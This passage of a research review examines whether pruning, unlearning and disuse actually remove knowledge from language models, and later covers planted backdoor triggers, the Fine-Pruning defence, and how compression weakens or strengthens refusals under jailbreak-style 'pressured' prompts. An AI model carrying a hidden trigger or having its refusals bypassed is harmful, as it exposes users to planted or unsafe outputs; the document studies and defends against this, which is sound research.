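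The study is also weaker evidence about stored facts than it seems, because every prompt included a passage to answer from. The model did not need to remember when the Azores were discovered if it could find the date in the passage. The wrong options were answers to other questions, so the right one was probably often the only option in the passage. The results therefore show that pruning can make an available answer harder to produce, but not that a fact stored only in the weights survives. Jin and colleagues found that pruning harms recall from the weights sooner than it harms reading from the prompt.

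### What further training restores in pruned models

A pruned model can also fail a test because it no longer does what the prompt asks. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, removed attention heads and neurons from Llama 3.1 8B. With 30% pruned, its score for following instructions dropped from 0.74 to 0.41. Its knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly, and with 50% pruned it kept over half its original accuracy on them. The team attributes much of the loss on other tasks to missing answers or answers in the wrong form.

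If so, training on instructions should restore some of the lost performance without reteaching any facts. Brief training on everyday instructions raised the average score by 1.0 point, and training on mathematical problems raised it by 0.5. Both gains were small, so most of the damage remained.

Longer or more closely matched training can restore much more. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), a Llama model with whole layers removed solved 0.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 79.3% before pruning. Retraining it on the original model's solutions to similar problems raised this to 51.5% at best. A Mistral model that originally solved 46.1% recovered to only 11.3%. It is hard to tell how much of the recovery was old ability returning, because the retraining could also have taught the skill again.

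*Small LLMs* (2026) compares a pruned model with a control, a new model of the same size. The pruned model was trained on 200 billion tokens, pruned by half, and retrained on 50 billion, while the control was trained from scratch on 50 billion. With one pruning method, perplexity on web text was 14.60 for the pruned model and 17.47 for the control, so the surviving weights helped considerably. But perplexity on web text mostly reflects common material, so the benefit may not extend to rare facts.

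Scores after retraining do not always fall as more of a model is pruned. Siam and colleagues found that a small programming model did better after fine-tuning when they first pruned 10% or 15% of it than when they pruned 5%.

### Unlearned models need a control

Repeated sampling makes unlearned models appear to remember a great deal, partly because some of their correct answers are guesses. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked models about invented authors and counted how often at least one of several sampled answers revealed the fact. They included a control model that had never seen the facts.

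| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| After unlearning with NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Control that never saw the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| After the team's own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

After 128 attempts, the unlearned model was only 12 points ahead of the control. In another test, the question was which bus would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. A control that had never seen the article also came up with the correct answer, 669, within 64 attempts.

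If the team's own method had deleted the model's knowledge of these authors, the model should give the right answer as often as the control does. It does so only 4.1% of the time, less often than the control, so it has probably learned to avoid the right answer.

Information can also remain inside a model that never outputs it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked an unlearned model what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, and it answered 2004. They then trained a small decoder on other questions from the forget set to read answers from one of the model's later layers. The decoder gave the correct year, 2005.

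Their mathematical analysis shows how this can happen. A language model's last step turns its internal state *R* into a score for every token, *WR* + *b*. Suppose the year is encoded along a direction *v*. Moving the state a distance *t* along *v* changes the scores by

*t* · *Wv*

If all the entries of *Wv* are equal, every token's score changes by the same amount, and the probabilities stay the same. The year then cannot be inferred from the output, although the internal state still contains it. An unlearning method could therefore pass any test of the model's answers without deleting anything.

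*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), an audit of 398 unlearned models, reports that a model's remaining internal access to the unlearned knowledge predicts how readily it recovers that knowledge when retrained.

### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Retraining a model on a forgotten fact may teach it the fact again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by retraining unlearned models on some of the targeted facts and testing them on others. One set of facts was the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, so learning some would not reveal the rest. For facts from the models' original training, accuracy on the facts left out of retraining returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of this accuracy, but most of the facts had evidently survived.

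The clearest evidence comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. Yet when the team trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

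Lee and colleagues also trained a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Hidden knowledge of Korean had stayed in the old weights when their behaviour was changed, but it did not carry over when new weights were trained to copy that behaviour.

Unlearning can do lasting damage if it is forceful enough. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent at different strengths to carry out 100 successive unlearning requests on a 6-billion-parameter model. They then briefly retrained it on the material it was meant to forget.

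| Strength of each step | Accuracy measured on | Before | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Forget set | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Moderate | Retain set | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Six times stronger | Forget set | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Six times stronger | Retain set | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Both versions looked ruined after unlearning, but the moderate one regained its accuracy on the retain set without seeing that material again, so the ability must have survived. The stronger version did not recover, but it had lost everything else along with the target.

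Permanently removing only the target knowledge is harder but may be possible. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining a model on two of five unlearned topics brought back only 9 of 60 answers on the other three, even after 1,000 steps. Failure to recover knowledge is weaker evidence of deletion than recovery is of retention, because a different attack might still succeed.

### Knowledge that fades without practice

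A model that learns something and then trains only on other material is a closer parallel to disuse than pruning or unlearning, in which someone deliberately alters the model. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models this way to imitate children adopted into a country with a different language. After a switch from German to French, one model's accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as when its output stage received scrambled input (25.4%).

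Models retrained in their first language still learned it 14% faster than models that had never heard it. The traces of that language were mainly in the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound, and the advantage disappeared when the team replaced those layers with ones from a model that had never heard the language. Similarly, Korean-born adults who grew up in Sweden or the Netherlands relearn Korean sound contrasts faster than people who never heard Korean as children.

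Individual facts leave traces too. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a model invented facts, such as that "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Comparison versions of the model were trained on the same names and words but never on the link between them. After further training on unrelated facts had weakened the link, the original model relearned it faster than the comparison versions learned it. The saving was modest, at about 18% of the updates needed to teach a new fact, and the model had only partly forgotten the facts.

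A model may also fail to produce a fact because it gives a newer one instead. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), facts that a model could no longer give in answer to any question kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when the model learned them. The model often answered with the fact it had learned most recently. This resembles competition between axons, except that the older fact remains in the model.

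### How the test changes the order of loss

An axon branch that has withdrawn from a muscle fibre can't make the fibre contract, because it no longer touches it. When Turney and Lichtman destroyed the competing axons, some withdrawn axons grew back. Pruning similarly removes a weight by setting it to zero, but the knowledge that weight supported may survive, since a fact usually depends on many weights. Knowledge may also survive unlearning by further training, which typically removes no weights. The closest match to a withdrawn axon is the new network that Lee and colleagues trained, which never contained connections shaped by Korean.

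Premise 5 therefore does not always hold, and this affects which knowledge seems to disappear first. Suppose pruning changes the probabilities of a rare and a common answer as follows.

| | Rare fact | Common fact |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, before pruning | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Best wrong answer, before pruning | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Right answer, after pruning | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Best wrong answer, after pruning | 0.36 | 0.25 |

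If the model always gives its most probable answer, it loses the rare fact and keeps the common one. Yet the rare answer has lost only 15% of its probability, while the common one has lost 39%. Ten samples would include the rare answer with a probability of

1 − 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 98%

The rare fact failed first because its correct answer started only slightly ahead of the alternatives, not because pruning did more to remove it. A model could stop giving such a fact in its free answers before most others, yet still hold it in its weights after most others are gone. None of the recovery experiments above sorted facts by how often they appeared in training, so how often this happens to rare knowledge is unknown.

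Wen and colleagues' language tests show that the order can change in practice. Performance on free answers dropped much more in Swahili than in Bengali or Telugu, so Swahili looks like the most fragile of the three on that test. But drawing ten samples recovered correct answers to most of the questions the model had got wrong in Swahili and to very few in the other two, including some that the original model had also got wrong. Bengali and Telugu fared worse when judged by what sampling could not recover.

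## Refusals, hidden triggers and other rare behaviours

Some of a model's rarest behaviours are important for safety. A language model may refuse requests to help with a crime, though few users make them. It may also contain a backdoor, a harmful response that someone planted during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If rarely used behaviours disappear first, pruning should remove the backdoor, but it should also remove a refusal that makes the model safer.

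### Forgetting by disuse

In *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, a research agenda from December 2023, Casper proposed that models in high-stakes settings should know only what their intended tasks require. Developers could name unwanted capabilities and remove them, as in unlearning, or specify what to keep and let the rest fade through disuse, which is passive forgetting. The advantage of passive forgetting is that a model can lose a dangerous capability that nobody anticipated or even knew about.

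Further training on the permitted tasks probably won't by itself make a model forget its other abilities. Casper cites evidence that large language models resist forgetting abilities they are no longer trained on, and that fine-tuning leaves most of their internal mechanisms in place. Pruning looked more promising, because a network pruned to do well on a few tasks tends to get worse at others, but nobody had systematically studied using it for this purpose.

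Dong and colleagues have since come close to testing this on DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts model. When they used mathematics problems to choose which experts to keep, the pruned model scored 46.1% on programming and 46.9% on difficult science questions. When they used examples from those subjects instead, it scored 61.1% and 70.1%. The neglected skills weakened but did not disappear, so a dangerous skill could also survive this kind of pruning. One reason, according to *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), is that a skill may not sit in any particular set of components, so pruning can't neatly separate wanted skills from unwanted ones.

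### Pruning neurons that clean data leave idle

Backdoors seem better suited to this approach, because a trigger may rely on neurons that ordinary inputs never activate. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses this idea to defend networks that classify images or sounds. The defender needs some examples without the trigger, but doesn't need to know what the trigger is.

1. Run the clean examples through the network and record the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, a late stage of processing.
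2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and check accuracy on clean examples after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by a chosen amount, such as 4%.
4. Retrain the network briefly on clean examples.

Pruning first removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs used, then the trigger's neurons, and finally those needed for clean inputs. The triggers stopped working reliably only after 68–82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, at which point accuracy on clean inputs had barely changed.

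The team tested the defence on three networks with planted triggers. The table shows how often each trigger worked. For traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, it shows the share of normal accuracy that the trigger removed.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
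| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Retraining alone often failed because neurons that are inactive on clean examples receive no gradient. With both pruning and retraining, accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

This is an almost pure case of "use it or lose it", because the rule ranks neurons only by activity. But the triggers were not necessarily rare in training, since half of the traffic-sign network's training images contained one. The defence worked because the triggers were missing from the clean examples used as calibration data.

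An attacker can also make a trigger share neurons with ordinary behaviour, so that low activity on clean data no longer reveals it. Retraining is then more useful than pruning, because clean examples activate the shared neurons. On these networks, the full defence cut the attack's success rate to zero for faces and spoken digits and to 37% for traffic signs.

The method has not carried over easily to language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) points out that most pruning defences assume a fixed list of possible labels, and that triggers work differently in models that generate text. Casper also mentions early results in which further training undid attempts to remove a capability by pruning neurons.

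### Refusals lost and refusals gained

Pruning might also remove safeguards. Models learn most of their refusals late in training, and ordinary web text contains few examples of them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* that refusals depend on small weights, which magnitude pruning deletes without lowering scores on standard tests.

They gave six models the same 100 harmful prompts before and after pruning. They report how many prompts each model stopped refusing, and how many answers changed between refusal and compliance in either direction. Subtracting the first number from the second gives the number of new refusals. These are the results with 20% of the weights removed.

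| Model | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 44 | 40 |

Pruning does not seem to remove refusals selectively, which would make losses greatly outnumber gains. The two are nearly equal, and at 10% sparsity the models gained more refusals (35) than they lost (28). Storing each weight in only four bits, which removes no weights, had a similar effect, with 34 refusals lost and 46 gained. Both kinds of compression seem to have changed borderline decisions in both directions. This is still a problem for a developer who tested only the original model, since the pruned one may answer a prompt that the original refused. Some of the gains may not be real, because the test counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal"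 or "dangerous" as a refusal.

### When everything else breaks too

Heavier pruning reduces refusals more clearly, but it also damages much else. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small language models. The models refused 66–97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29–51% afterwards.

After a correction for guessing, the models kept 29–64% of their safety score, which rewards refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones. On average, safety was the second most durable of the six abilities tested. Calling other software with the right commands and solving mathematical problems suffered far more, and no model kept more than 7% of its original score on either. Missing calibration data can't explain the loss of refusals here, because the examples used to choose the layers included safety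 prompts.

Damaged models can also appear to comply when they are no longer making sense. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used another language model to separate real refusals from incoherent replies. They applied Wanda to LLaVA 13B, which takes both images and text. At 50% sparsity, refusals of harmful requests fell from 39% to 22%, but compliance also fell, from 61% to 56%, because incoherent replies rose from zero to 22%. The change at 30% sparsity was small but more worrying, as refusals fell to 32% and compliance rose to 64%.

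To look for selective removal, the team then pruned half the weights in only the 30 components that seemed to contribute most to refusal. The model refused 32.5% of harmful requests, compared with 32.6% when they pruned random sets of components. Refusal in this model therefore seems to be widely spread, and general damage explains its decline better than the loss of a few special components.

In contrast, *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) shows that the choice of which parts to remove can affect refusals. It compares an ordinary pruning method with one that protects circuits important to refusal. With 30% of Llama 2 7B pruned, the model was 57.5% accurate at deciding when to refuse under the ordinary method and 74.1% accurate under the protective one. Models may also differ in how widely refusal is spread across their parts.

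If a safeguard is fragile because it depends on too few neurons, training might fix that. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually removed such neurons during fine-tuning while training the rest of the model to behave safely without them. The resulting models withstood later pruning much better. The procedure resembles the way surviving axons take over vacated sites. The results suggest that a rarely used behaviour can be robust if enough of the network supports it.

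### Putting refusals in the calibration data

Refusals are scarce in both the training data and the calibration data, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) changed only the calibration data. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of two Llama models, calibrating on either harmful requests that a model had refused or everyday instructions with safety-related ones filtered out. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model failed to refuse. In the "pressured" tests, the requests included extra text meant to get around refusals.

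| Model and test | Unpruned | Sample with refusals | Sample without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, plain | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 2 7B, pressured | 9 | 13 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B, pressured | 1 | 4 | 13 |

(The plain requests also lacked the models' usual chat formatting, which may be why the unpruned Llama 2 did worse on them.)

After pruning removed half their weights, the two models still refused plain requests almost as reliably as before, even when the calibration sample contained no refusals. Their refusals became noticeably weaker under pressure, and including refusals in the sample prevented about three-quarters of that loss. The absence of refusals from the calibration data therefore explains much of the damage in these two models, but only under pressure. The protection may not extend to other kinds of requests, because the calibration and test requests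 came from the same collection.

Magnitude pruning raised Llama 2's failures to refuse plain requests from 16 to 60. General damage to the model is a serious possible cause, because the test counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, even if it was nonsense. The same method also damaged Llama 3 so badly that Chhabra and Khalili left out its results.

They also found that the pruned models kept an internal signal for refusing: like the original models, the pruned ones had a single direction along which activations on harmful requests differ from those on harmless ones. This direction was sometimes at a slightly different place in the network than in the original, and strengthening it made the pruned models refuse even harmless requests. A weakened refusal can thus resemble a demoted answer, in that the mechanism is still present but determines the output less often.

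Disuse may matter more during retraining, when the weights can change. One of the models Dhoka and colleagues studied, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones before pruning. After pruning and retraining on a mixture with no safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture with safety examples restored the original refusal behaviour, including refusals of about half of the harmless prompts.

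### When pruned models refuse more

Pruning sometimes increases refusals unintentionally. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) used Wanda to prune the attention layers of three models, then tested them on 225 harmful tasks, each presented in ten prompts designed to get round refusals. Llama 2 Chat refused more often than the unpruned model at 10% and 20% sparsity, but less often at 30%. Vicuna also improved with moderate pruning, while Mistral hardly changed.

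Llama 2 Chat had the most safety training of the three and gained the most, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pruning removes safeguards first. General damage can't explain the gain, because the team counted incomplete and irrelevant answers as failures to refuse. The team suggests that moderate pruning made the model less easily distracted by the story surrounding a request. The effect was tiny on another set of 5,720 prompts, where refusals rose only from 5,699 to 5,706 at 20% sparsity. The team concentrated on attention layers because pruning those helped most, so the same amount of pruning across a whole model may not help.

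Developers can also prune a model to make it refuse more. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) used a version of Wanda to score each weight, once on unsafe responses and once on safe ones, and removed the weights whose unsafe score was high relative to their safe score. Deleting about 3% of Mistral 7B's weights cut its unsafe responses from 22.8% to 1.2%. It also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 22.7% to 46.0%, and lowered its score for general usefulness from 8.07 to 7.13. As in unlearning, the developers' choice of examples determined which behaviour was removed, regardless of how common it had been in training.

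### Truthfulness and bias

Adding the missing material to the calibration data does not always help. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) tests whether a simple classifier can tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The classifier's average accuracy was 92.9% on the original model and 84.6% after pruning with Wanda calibrated on web text. With questions about truthfulness added to the calibration data, it was 84.2%. With three other pruning methods, the extra questions improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. The drop in accuracy therefore looks more like the result of general damage than of a gap in the calibration data, although different questions might have worked better.

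*Beyond Perplexity* (2024) finds that compression can make a model produce less toxic text while worsening how it represents social groups. It also finds that stronger compression affects some groups more than others, and an average over all groups can hide the differences between them.

Changing what the pruning rule is designed to preserve may have more effect than changing the sample. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a measure of bias to SparseGPT's objective. Although this term doesn't target refusals, the resulting models gave fewer unsafe responses than models pruned with ordinary SparseGPT in all three model families tested.
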